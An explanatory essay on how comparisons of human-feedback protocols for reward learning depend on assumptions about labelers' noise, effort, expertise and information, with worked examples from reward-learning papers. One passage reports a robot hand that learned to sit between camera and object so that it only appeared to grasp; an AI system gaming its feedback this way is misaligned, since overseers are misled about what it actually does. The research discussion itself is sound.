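# Unequal assumptions about the human when feedback protocols are compared

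## What a comparison of feedback protocols assumes about people

Developers of AI systems collect human feedback because they cannot express most of what they want a system to do as a formula for a computer to optimise. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, or for how a robot arm should pass someone a cup without alarming them, but people can recognise both when they see them. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models.

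Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to exploit that gap. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. First, people judge samples of the system's output. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that predicts those judgments. Finally, they train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

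A feedback protocol specifies what people see when they are asked for a judgment, what question they answer, and how their answers are used. The choice of protocol matters partly because judgments are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at roughly $500,000. Researchers therefore compare protocols, and every comparison needs either people or assumptions about people.

### The forms of feedback

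The most common form of feedback is the pairwise preference, in which the labeler (the person who gives the feedback, or a program standing in for one) sees two outputs and picks the better. A rating places a single output on a scale, such as 1 to 5. In a demonstration, the labeler does the task, by writing the ideal answer or steering the robot, and the system learns from the example. In a correction, the labeler improves what the system did. In a critique, the labeler explains in words what is right or wrong with an output. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the labeler, called the judge, decides which to believe. Researchers designed debate for questions too hard for a labeler to judge unaided.

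*MAVRL* (2026) describes a method for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback at once and tests each kind in a small grid world. Demonstrations identified the reward along the expert's path but left it uncertain across large regions. Preferences gave information about more of the grid, but sometimes led the learner to overvalue squares that agents often merely pass through. Ratings located the goal but gave little information about its surroundings.

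The forms of feedback also require different things of the person. A preference does not record how much better the winner is, as Casper and colleagues point out. A rating does, but people calibrate ratings poorly and disagree more about them. Corrections take relatively high effort and depend on the labeler's skill. Critiques can convey a lot at once, but loose language is hard for developers to turn into a training signal.

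### Where people enter the efficiency claim

Papers in this literature usually report that one method needs fewer human labels than another. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, defines the goal of the field as training an agent to behave as a person wants "using as few queries as possible".

A finding that one feedback protocol outperforms another is a claim about the people in each arm as well as the algorithms. An arm is one of the protocols under comparison, together with its labelers, budget and aids. An arm's human model is everything the comparison assumes about the labeler in that arm. A difference between two human models can by itself produce the headline result. Such a difference can appear in four places.

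Noise is the difference between a labeler's answers and their considered judgment, or the truth where someone knows it. It may be random or systematic. Many experiments use an oracle, a simulated labeler that always gives the correct answer according to a known reward. If one arm has an oracle and the other has fallible people, the oracle's arm starts with a large advantage. Casper and colleagues cite three language-model projects in which labelers agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement is honest difference of opinion, but some is probably error.

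Counting labels also assumes that every answer requires the same time, pay and mental effort. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a program to separate positive words from negative ones and timed how long people took to answer different questions. When people picked the most extreme word from a list of ten, the program's error fell faster per answer than with lists of three, but more slowly per second of the labeler's time. Papers also disagree about which forms of feedback take more mental effort. According to Casper and colleagues, scoring an output takes more cognitive effort than comparing two, but Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite an experiment in which people found rating less taxing than comparing. Both could be right about their own tasks, which is a good reason not to apply either finding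 to a new task.

The question put to labelers tends to introduce unstated assumptions about their expertise, meaning what they know or can do that bears on the judgment. Someone who can see that a proof is wrong may be unable to repair it, so a correction protocol requires a better-qualified person than a preference protocol does. A researcher who simulates corrections by inserting the best possible fix assumes an expert labeler without accounting for the added expertise.

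The last of the four is information access, or what the labeler may see, such as source texts, answer keys or scores. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a robot hand from flat images. The robot learned to place its hand between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. More careful labelers would have had the same trouble with the same images.

Extra information can be as much of a problem as missing information. In the human study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's true score displayed above it. The paper argues that the score served only as a tiebreaker, and that in comparisons of this kind most labelers preferred the lower-scoring clip anyway because it looked less clumsy. This is a fair answer for pairs on which people have a view. But on ambiguous pairs, where an unaided person would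 have guessed, the volunteers could see the simulator's answer, which would put a rival arm without the display at a disadvantage.

### The choice rule and its one parameter

Researchers usually model noise in preferences with the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, meaning how good each really is by the labeler's lights, then the probability that the labeler picks A is

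P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

The number β is the rationality coefficient. The labeler picks at random when β is zero and always picks the better option as β goes to infinity.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β·r(A)) gives a simpler form, 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[r(A) − r(B)])). If A is better by one unit of reward, a labeler with β = 1 picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and so gets more than a quarter of such questions wrong. A labeler with β = 3 picks A with probability of about 0.95 and gets about a twentieth wrong.

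A labeler's chance of error on a pair depends only on the product of β and the gap in reward. So β can be interpreted only with the units of the reward, and a labeler with a fairly high β will still choose almost at random on pairs that are nearly tied. Two arms can have the same β but quite different error rates only because one uses pairs that are closer in reward.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended the same rule to other forms of feedback by treating each as a noisy choice from a set of options, even where nobody lays the options out. A preference is a choice between two trajectories (complete runs of behaviour). A demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have shown, and a correction is a choice from all the ways of pushing the robot off its course. The formula stays the same except that the sum in the denominator runs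 over more options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations and corrections this way.

This unification still requires someone to choose β for every form of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that earlier work often omitted β, which amounts to setting it to 1, or gave every form the same fixed value.

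### An invented example in which the ranking reverses

In a made-up example, Protocol A reaches a target level of performance with 600 yes/no answers from an oracle labeler, which is always correct. Protocol B needs 900 answers to reach the same target, and its labelers get 10% of them wrong. The paper's abstract would report that A needs a third fewer labels.

To put the two on the same footing, one needs to know how much a wrong answer now and then costs. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information. Errors lower that ceiling by an amount that depends on the entropy

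H(e) = −e·log₂(e) − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

where e is the probability that an answer is wrong. H(e) measures the uncertainty about whether any given answer is an error. It is 0 when answers are never wrong and reaches 1 at e = 0.5, where they are coin tosses. A standard result of information theory is that a yes/no answer which is wrong at random with probability e carries at most 1 − H(e) bits. For e = 0.1 the two terms of H come to 0.332 and 0.137, so H is 0.469 and each answer carries at most 0.531 bits. One wrong answer in ten destroys nearly half the information, because the learner cannot tell which one it is.

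Suppose, as an idealisation, that the number of labels a protocol needs is inversely proportional to the information in each label. With labelers as fallible as B's, A would need 600 / 0.531, or about 1,130 answers. We could instead make the same adjustment to B by giving it an oracle.

| | Labels needed with no errors | Labels needed with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 600 (given) | about 1,130 |
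| Protocol B | about 478 | 900 (given) |

B does better in both columns. A's lead came from comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one. If B's labelers are still wrong 10% of the time, the two protocols tie when A's labelers are wrong about 6% of the time, so A would keep its lead only if people answer its questions with an error rate below 6%.

The scaling is rough because it treats errors as independent and equally likely on easy and hard questions, whereas the Bradley-Terry rule puts most of them on close calls. Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of error with scripted labelers. One labeler followed the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1. The other answered perfectly except for a random 10% of flipped answers, a setting that *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses alongside a harsher 20%. Two leading algorithms that had learned well from correct labels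 often performed poorly with either labeler. Systematic error is worse, since labelers who all share a bias will teach it more firmly with 1,130 answers than with 600. The figure of 1,130 shows the direction of the correction and gives a rough idea of its size, but a real comparison would need to rerun A with noisy labels.

### Measured and assumed differences

Giving both arms the same error rate, cost per answer and knowledge is often wrong too, because people's feedback may really differ in these respects between protocols. For example, if A collects preferences and B collects demonstrations with a joystick that people fumble, assuming 10% errors in both arms treats the demonstrations as more reliable than real people would make them.

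It matters whether a difference in how people behave under two protocols was measured or assumed. If people answered in both arms and someone recorded how often they erred or how long they took, the difference was measured, and it belongs in the comparison because it is part of what each protocol is like to use. Assumed differences come from a default setting, a simulation or a decision about whom to recruit. They may be real, but the result is conditional on them until someone checks, as it is when the comparison assumes that people behave the same under both protocols.

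*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tested its method's assumption that preference questions take less effort than further demonstrations, with twelve people in each group. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for those who answered preference questions and 31.7 for those who demonstrated by moving the robot by hand. Although the groups were small, the gap is large enough to justify using different effort figures for that robot and that way of demonstrating. It would be weak evidence about the effort of typing a model answer for a chatbot.

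By contrast, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses a single parameter to add noise to several forms of feedback, on the basis that a given setting corresponds to "a comparable degree of perturbation" in each. The researchers concede that their treatment of demonstrations is simplistic. Comparable perturbation of the data is also not the same as comparable human error, which can only be measured by studying people.

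Using the same β for every form of feedback can still favor one form. Ghosal and colleagues computed how much a learner could gain from the best available question of each form when the person was equally rational in all of them. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β, but preferences overtook them at low β. This is because a nearly random demonstrator picks from a huge set of options, many of which reveal nothing about the reward, while a preference question can limit even an erratic person to two options that both bear on it. The value a researcher picks for a shared β may therefore determine which form comes out ahead. Ghosal and colleagues recommend fitting β separately for each form, from feedback that people give while pursuing a known reward, and they tried this with seven users. They did not account for the time and mental effort each question takes, which they leave to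 future work.

Equal budgets raise the same difficulty. Kharyal and colleagues argue for ratings partly on the grounds that a preference conveys "only a single bit", so preferences may take more human time in total. A five-point rating can carry up to log₂5, or 2.3 bits, if the rater makes no errors. In their main test against preference methods, they gave every method the same number of labels and computed all the labels from the simulator's own reward. Their rating method reached higher final performance than every rival in four of six tasks. Each preference involves two clips, so, as they point out, a person giving preferences would have had to watch twice as many clips as a person giving ratings. If viewing time is what matters, this makes the result for ratings look stronger.

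The error rates are less settled. Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, who reported a low workload (2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7) and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores. The simulated raters could do this only when the two scores fell on either side of a boundary between classes. Kharyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people care about things the simulator's reward misses, though some of the variation could equally be noise. The participants gave ratings but no preferences, so the study could not show which kind of feedback people give more reliably.

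## Listing what each protocol assumes about its labelers

Papers seldom list everything an arm assumes about its labelers in one place, so anyone who runs or judges a comparison has to assemble the list. The simplest way is to fill in a table with a column for each arm and a row for each thing about the labelers that could affect the result. Nine rows cover most comparisons.

| Row | What to write down | Where papers tend to put it |
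|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Crowd workers, specialists, the researchers, a script, an AI model | Recruitment paragraph; for scripts, the code |
| What they see | Clips, source texts, scores, answer keys | Interface screenshots, instructions to labelers |
| Error model | How often answers are wrong, and in what way | Noise settings in simulation code; agreement rates in an appendix |
| Items answered | Number of answers that reach the learner | Main text or a table of settings |
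| Time per item | Viewing, thinking and answering | Payment details, if anywhere |
| Skipped or discarded items | Ties, refusals, failed attempts, filtered labels | Pseudocode, data-processing scripts |
| Training | Tutorials, practice rounds, qualifying tests | Appendix on data collection |
| Software or AI help | Suggested answers, playback, rewinding | Screenshots, simulation code |
| Preparation by others | Making the clips, writing reference answers, labeling data for tuning | Scattered, often in the description of the dataset |

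It helps to note beside each entry whether it was measured, assumed, or not reported. An unreported entry should stay blank rather than be set to zero, because labelers may have spent a morning in training even if the paper doesn't mention it.

The last row is the easiest to overlook. A labeler can choose between two summaries in about a minute, but only after someone has written the instructions and a person or a model has produced both summaries.

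The main text of a paper often gives a simplified account, so any released code is worth reading. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-examined papers on training networks to place similar images close together. The code for one 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters during training, which improved accuracy on one dataset by 2 points, according to a comment in the code. The paper never mentioned the freezing. Screenshots can matter as much. The human study in *Residual Reward Models* displayed the true scores, which belong in the second row of the sheet because a count of labels would not reveal them.

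### Six kinds of feedback from one simulator

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, is a good paper to practise on because it compares more kinds of feedback than most and documents its simulation in unusual detail. Of its ten simulated tasks, six involve teaching a body to move, three involve driving, and one involves a robot arm. For each task, the researchers generated six kinds of labels without human labelers. They then trained a reward model on each kind and an agent on each reward model.

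Four of the six kinds of feedback are ratings (from 1 to 10), comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two are descriptions, in which the labeler assigns a value to a type of situation and action (such as leaning forward at a certain speed), and descriptive preferences, in which the labeler picks the better of two such types.

All the labels came from one collection of clips, each up to 50 steps long, recorded from agents at 20 stages of training. A clip's return is its total reward, with later steps counting slightly less. For ratings, a script divided the range of returns into ten equal bands. For comparisons, it picked the clip with the higher return.

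Demonstrations and corrections needed a skilled performer. The simulator reset to a clip's starting state, and four expert agents, already trained on the true reward, each played on from there. The attempt with the highest return became the label.

For descriptions, a clustering algorithm sorted the steps from all the clips into 10,000 groups of similar situations and actions, and the script averaged the true reward within each group.

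In the completed sheet below, kinds of feedback that had the same labeler share a column.

| | Ratings and comparisons | Demonstrations and corrections | Descriptions and descriptive preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A script | The best of four expert agents on each item | A script |
| What they see | The true return of each clip | The simulator's state; a script picks the best attempt by its true return | The true reward of every step |
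| Error model | None at first; later, noise in ratings or returns | None at first; later, noise in recorded states and actions (demonstrations) or returns (corrections) | None at first; later, noise in group averages |
| Items answered | 10,000 of each | 10,000 of each | 10,000 of each |
| Time per item | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Skipped or discarded items | Pairs with nearly equal returns | Three losing attempts per item, and any winner that fails to beat the original clip | Blank |
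| Training | None needed | 100,000 to 2 million steps of practice per expert, on the true reward | None needed |
| Software or AI help | Rating bands fitted to the full set of returns | A simulator that can return to any saved state | An algorithm that groups similar steps |
| Preparation by others | Training the agents shown in the clips | The same, plus random clips to contrast with the demonstrations | The same as for ratings |

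If people had to do the work, the row for items answered would be the least fair in the sheet, even though it looks the fairest. Ten thousand comparisons are a large but ordinary labeling job, while ten thousand expert demonstrations of how to control a simulated humanoid may be more than anyone could supply. Each demonstration also represents four attempts, so the experts made at least 40,000 attempts.

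The four experts also differed in skill, with average scores on the Walker2d task ranging from about 3,700 to about 5,860. Choosing the best attempt on each item therefore gives the demonstration arm more skill than any single demonstrator has.

The filter on failures further helps the arm that uses demonstrations and corrections. The main text says that corrections count only if they improve on the original clip, and the pseudocode in an appendix applies the same rule to demonstrations. A human teacher's failures would end up in the dataset, or would at least have to be paid for. The script also filters comparisons, dropping any pair whose returns differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This filter probably helps only a little, since it would remove about 6% of randomly drawn pairs if returns followed a bell curve.

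The oracle for descriptions was the most generous. Ten thousand clips of 50 steps contain up to 500,000 steps, so the average description covers about 50 of them, and it gives the simulator's own reward as a number. With ratings and comparisons, the reward model must infer which moments in a clip earned the reward, but descriptions remove that problem. No person could state such numbers that precisely, and if someone could, developers would have little need to learn the reward from feedback.

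### Results with perfect and noisy labels

With perfect labels, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best on Swimmer. Agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the experts on three tasks. On others, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents trained on learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

The order also depended on the number of labels. When Metz and colleagues supplied fewer, comparisons still performed relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. The researchers are cautious about this result because they drew the smaller sets from the full one and kept the same rating bands and 10,000 groups. Someone who started with few labels would have had to form coarser groups.

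The study's single noise parameter, which the researchers write as β, works in the opposite direction to the rationality coefficient, since a larger value means more noise. Its effect depends on the kind of feedback. At a setting of 0.1, a rating shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point on the ten-point scale. For comparisons, the script adds noise to each clip's return, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the range of returns, and then picks the winner again. If two clips' returns differ by a tenth of that range, the noise reverses their order about 24% of the time. If they differ by three tenths, it does so less than 2% of the time. (These percentages ignore a refinement that keeps noisy values within the original range.)

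For demonstrations, by contrast, the same setting shifts each recorded state and action by about a tenth of its own standard deviation. A set of numbers usually has a range several times its standard deviation, so by this measure demonstrations are shifted less.

Demonstrations are also better protected from noise. To train the reward model, the researchers paired each demonstration with a clip of random behavior, which worked better than other imperfect clips, and labeled the demonstration as better. Noise never reverses this label, and a slightly noisy expert demonstration is still better than random behavior, so the label stays correct. At the same noise setting, the reward model learns the wrong answer for a quarter of the closer comparisons. The researchers considered flipping the demonstration labels as well, but decided against it because human demonstrators don't make that kind of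 error. That seems right, but it means the noise parameter cannot degrade the two kinds of feedback equally.

As noise increased, reward models trained on descriptions stayed most closely correlated with the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation. Those trained on demonstrations started with a lower correlation that changed less. The agents were often surprisingly unaffected, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that noise keeps the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs that are almost identical.

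The robustness of descriptions could be a real property of that kind of feedback, or it could come from the formula, which gives each of the 10,000 values its own independent error. Independent errors largely cancel when a model fits a smooth function through many points. But a person who overvalues speed would make the same mistake in every group that involves speed, and those errors would not cancel.

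Metz and colleagues raise several of these problems themselves. They consider the study's biggest limitation to be probably that ratings and descriptions come from the true reward, while demonstrations come from experts who may not behave optimally. They add that their noise may understate human error in comparisons, because real labelers also misclick and misunderstand, and they ask for studies with people to set the values. The project page for *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* lists real human feedback as a next step.

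The sheet does little to weaken the paper's broadest conclusion, that given plenty of accurate labels, several kinds of feedback besides comparisons can train good agents in these simulators. The finding that a reward model's correlation with the true reward hardly predicts the resulting agent's performance is also fairly safe, because it concerns trained models and does not depend on whether people could have supplied the labels. On the Humanoid task, for example, demonstrations led to a low correlation but near-expert agents.

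The ranking of the six kinds of feedback is much weaker evidence about what to collect from people. Descriptions rank first, but this depends on a labeler who knows the true reward of each step, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in the real world. The results on noise hold only for these formulas.

*MAVRL*, a later paper with three of the same authors, illustrates two rows of the sheet. It describes its budget as "identical numbers of feedback samples" for each kind, but its settings list 64 preferences and one demonstration in the grid worlds, and 256 preferences and 32 demonstrations in a lunar-landing game. Unequal numbers may well be more realistic, since a demonstration usually takes longer to give than a preference. But the number of preferences per demonstration falls from 64 to 8 between those tasks, and because all the feedback is simulated,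 neither ratio is based on measured human effort.

The same paper tests what happens when the error model is wrong. On one grid world, where 100 is near-optimal and 0 is random, a learner given the correct noise level for its labelers scored 80.4 from demonstrations and 59.2 from preferences. When that single entry in the sheet was wrong, with labelers noisier than the learner assumed, the demonstration score fell 65 points to 15.0 and the preference score fell only to 46.9, which reversed the order. These are averages of ten runs with large standard errors (10.7 and 14.5), and on a second grid world both scores collapsed, so the reversal is only suggestive.

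### What benchmark critiques found

Machine-learning researchers have had a similar problem when comparing algorithms. Most algorithms have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (how large a step the program takes at each update), which developers choose by trial and error. An algorithm will usually score better if its developers try more settings.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used the same automatic tuner on an old design, the LSTM of 1997, and two newer ones. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. In published results on a standard collection of text, one of the newer designs, the recurrent highway network, had scored 65.4, and the best earlier LSTM of similar size had scored 69.0. After tuning, the LSTM reached 58.3 and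 the highway network 62.2.

Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more extensively, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a model. The same thing probably happens with feedback protocols. A team that has spent months on a new way of collecting corrections will have reworked its interface and instructions many times, but may take the baseline's preference interface from someone else's code.

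Weak baselines can also spread from paper to paper. Many papers in the field that Musgrave and colleagues examined claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over a method from 2006. Its low scores seem to have come partly from a 2016 paper whose version of the method used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. Later papers mostly cited those scores without running the method again. When every method used the same network and was carefully tuned, the 2006 method correctly matched 68.1% of bird photographs, compared with 67.7% for the best other method, and 81.8% of car photographs, compared with 85.5%.

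Assumptions about labelers can spread from one paper to another. According to Metz and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues assumed in their 2017 work on RLHF that 10% of labels were wrong. The same figure appears in the scripted labelers of *B-Pref* and in robotics work from 2026. It may be about right for some tasks, but its repeated use is not evidence that it is accurate.

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tested methods that learn from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. Such methods have to beat a baseline trained on the labeled images alone, but two earlier papers had reported accuracies up to 15 points apart for ostensibly the same baseline. One of those papers had reported that its method cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%, a gain of about 22 points. When Oliver and colleagues gave every method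 and the baseline 1,000 tuning trials each, the same method cut the error rate from 20.26% to 16.37%, a gain of about 4 points. They also used a different network, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A simpler alternative that papers rarely reported, first training the network on another labeled dataset, had an error rate of 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best specialized method.

They also found that some studies used human labels they didn't count. On one benchmark, researchers trained models on 1,000 labeled images to imitate a shortage of labels, but chose hyperparameters using about 7,000 more. Anyone who really had those extra labels would train on them. A feedback study that tunes each arm against the simulator's true reward also uses uncounted labels, which belong in the preparation row.

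*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested claims that new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a language model during training, were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made the standard optimizer up to twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned version, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models tested.

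The recent critique closest to human feedback is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025). It compares eight ways of training a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Every method started from the same model, learned from the same pairs and went through the same kind of search over settings. On a summarization task, all eight had win rates between 87.2% and 92.6%. The weakest had gained 43.4 points after the researchers added and tuned one scaling parameter that its original version lacked. On harder tasks with larger models, however, methods that train on the difference between two answers beat methods that score each answer separately. Because the preference data were the same throughout, the researchers could attribute that gap to the algorithms. It is harder to isolate the cause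 of a gap between feedback protocols.

### Equal treatment of algorithms and of people

Even algorithms can need different settings for a fair comparison. Wen and colleagues found that the best value of one hyperparameter was about 0.6 for one optimizer and about 0.1 for a similar one, so a shared value would handicap at least one of them. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) reports that one of two language-model designs had the lower prediction error when both used the same hyperparameters. When each design got its own search over eight configurations, the other had the lower error, 4.308 compared with 4.543.

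Something similar may have affected the six kinds of feedback. In preliminary trials on one task, Metz and colleagues found that averaging several reward models improved results for comparisons and descriptions but worsened them for ratings, demonstrations and corrections. They then used averaging for all six kinds in the main experiments. The preliminary trials used a simpler set-up, so the effect on the main experiments is unknown, but they suggest that a seemingly neutral shared setting can favour some arms over others. A tenth row is worth adding to the sheet to record how much adjustment each arm received, from hyperparameters to interface design.

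Equal budgets also need to be large enough. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gave each algorithm up to 200 trials on each dataset. Most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50, but on continuous-control tasks the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to settle. Equalizing one quantity can also leave another unequal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a new optimizer did better for a given amount of data on all four workloads tested, but with equal training time the ranking depended on factors such as model size and implementation. Similarly, two protocols can use the same number of labels but different amounts of labeling time, so the sheet has a row for each.

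So far the analogy between tuning and human labelers works well. In debate research, for instance, the worry about weak baselines applies to consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge. The analogy fails on how much researchers can control. Oliver and colleagues could give every method 1,000 trials, and each trial started afresh. Researchers cannot give two groups of people the same error rate, and someone who has spent an hour on comparisons brings both practice and fatigue to the demonstrations that follow. Tuning also keeps only the best configuration, which later users can copy. Most projects could not staff a study arm that kept only the best of many labelers, much like one that takes the best of four experts on every item.

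To give each protocol an equal opportunity, researchers can allow the same number of pilot rounds for improving its interface and instructions, offer labelers in each arm the training their task requires, and apply the same rules for skipping and discarding answers. People will probably still be slower or less accurate in one arm than in another, so the sheet should record each measured difference and the number of people measured.

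## Choosing a common unit of human effort

A completed sheet might show 10,000 comparisons in one column and 500 corrections in the other. A reader needs a unit that applies to both to decide which arm required more human effort. Researchers have used at least five such units, and each can favor one protocol over another.

| Unit | What it leaves out | What it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | How long each answer takes | Protocols that ask for a lot in each answer, such as demonstrations |
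| Training pairs | Whether a person or a program made the pair | Protocols in which software turns one answer into many pairs |
| Minutes | Errors, strain and wages | Protocols that people can rush, or that need rare skills |
| Pay | Strain, and any time the fee does not cover | Protocols that cheaper labelers can carry out |
| Mental workload | How long the work lasts | Protocols made of mild work that goes on for hours |

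Minutes are usually the best main unit, provided that researchers report accuracy, pay and workload next to them.

### Why active learning stopped counting labels

Researchers in active learning ran into this problem well before RLHF. In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label next, usually those it predicts with the least confidence, to reduce the number of labels needed. Researchers usually measured success by how many labeled examples it took to reach a given accuracy. This assumes that every example takes the same effort to label, as does most of the work covered by *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022). But examples that are hard for a program are often hard for people too, so a method that needs fewer labels may choose the examples that take longest to label.

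Some researchers have tried finer measures of effort. *FOCAL* (2023), which introduces a video dataset with recorded labeling times, lists several from work on language: the number of brackets in a sentence, the decisions needed to choose its grammatical structure, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the length of a voicemail message. The survey concludes that annotation time is probably the best measure, especially for comparing different kinds of work, such as labeling data and writing rules. Corrections and comparisons differ from each other at least as much. Measuring time requires real annotators, which helps explain why so many papers count something else.

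Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017), in *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, ran the same comparison both ways while training a program to find medical problems, treatments and lab tests in clinical notes. Their active method picked sentences that the program was uncertain about and that were unlike one another, while the baseline picked sentences at random. In simulation, where every word counted as the same amount of effort, the active method had an F-measure of 0.713 after about 7,200 words, compared with 0.696 for random selection. The F-measure combines how many of the terms a program finds with how many of its finds are right.

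Two nurses then did the labeling, for two hours with each method. Random selection produced the better program for one nurse (0.680 against 0.666), and the active method did for the other (0.691 against 0.682). The actively chosen sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 11 or 12 for the random ones, and the nurses labeled about 2 a minute instead of 5.5. Measuring effort in words would not have corrected for this difference, because the nurses also read the chosen sentences more slowly, at about 54 words a minute compared with 62 to 68.

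Two nurses are too few to show which method is better, and both used random selection first and the active method a week later. The study is much stronger evidence that a method needing far fewer labels can still take as much of the annotator's time. The first nurse spent two hours on each method, labeling 232 sentences with the active method and 655 with random selection, and the resulting programs were about equally good.

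Active learning can also save annotators time. In *Markup*, a tool for annotating clinic letters, a model suggests the labels. Two annotators averaged about 37 minutes on a set of letters with suggestions and 48 without. The paper gives the saving as 14.2%, but 11 minutes out of 48 is 23%. Markup's model helped with the answers, whereas Chen and colleagues' program picked harder questions.

### Nine times faster per training pair

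Work on language models has added another unit to count, the training pair, which consists of a better answer and a worse one for the model to learn from. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that produces many of them. A labeler reads two long answers to a question about a document, highlights the passages they like or dislike, ticks reasons from a list, and picks the better answer. A language model then rewrites each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each new version forms a training pair with the one before it.

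The full protocol took 455 seconds for each pair of answers, 9% more than the 419 seconds for simply choosing between them (an A/B choice). An A/B choice yields one training pair, while the full protocol yields 10.4 on average, one from the choice and one from each rewriting step, with 4.7 steps per answer. The full protocol therefore takes 44 seconds per training pair, which CH-Wang and colleagues describe as "more than 9× faster". In a footnote, they caution against simply counting pairs and mention that their method did not train on the A/B choices. Leaving those out reduces the ratio to 8.7.

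Nearly all of this speed-up comes from software, since the labeler works slightly longer and the model writes the extra pairs. That is fine if the extra pairs improve the trained model. To test whether they do, four people judged 263 head-to-head comparisons between models trained in different ways. The researchers converted the results to Elo scores, which are chess ratings in which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of the time.

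| What the model learned from | Training pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (the starting model) | none | 1383 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | none | 1377 |
| Plain A/B choices | 277 | 1465 |
| The first edit to each answer | 277 | 1525 |
| Full rewrites (original against final version) | 277 | 1612 |
| Stepwise edits, cut to an equal number of pairs | 277 | 1620 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

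The last two rows differ only in the number of pairs. The one with 4.7 times as many scored 14 points better, a difference far too small to detect in a test of this size (the 95% interval runs from 120 points better to 105 points worse). So the speed-up per pair mostly produced extra pairs that improved the model little further.

The protocol still looks good when effort is measured in minutes. It took 9% more of the labeler's time per pair of answers, and the best model scored 169 points more than the one trained on plain choices, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, so it is fairly safe to say that the model is better, but not by how much. An automatic judge, used for many more comparisons, gave a lead of 253 points.

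The footnote on efficiency starts from a different score, describing an improvement from 1612 to 1634 for 9% more annotation time. But 1612 is the score for full rewrites, which need the same highlighted passages as stepwise edits, so both take the same labeler time. The extra 9% comes from moving from plain choices to highlighting, and the score with plain choices was 1465.

Starting from 1465 has a different problem, because the A/B arm skipped a stage of training. Every other preference-trained model first learned to imitate the final rewrites, which don't exist in a protocol that collects only choices. That stage alone gave no gain (1377 against 1383), so it is unlikely to explain a 169-point lead, but it may still have prepared the other models to learn more from their pairs. An extra arm could test this by training a model to imitate the answers labelers preferred before training it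 on the choices. A protocol that collects only choices does supply those answers.

Equal numbers of pairs can also take different amounts of time. Each session with two answers yields two full rewrites but only one A/B choice. If each A/B pair needed a separate session, 277 pairs would take about 32 hours, while 277 full rewrites would take about 17.5. By that estimate, the comparison favored the A/B arm by allowing it more human time.

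### The price of an explanation

The 9% figure also depends on how long the reading takes. CH-Wang and colleagues chose difficult questions and long answers, so highlighting added only 36 seconds to a seven-minute job. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional annotators took 56 or 57 seconds on average to compare chatbot replies in short conversations. Another 36 seconds would have made each judgment more than 60% longer, although shorter replies would presumably contain less to highlight.

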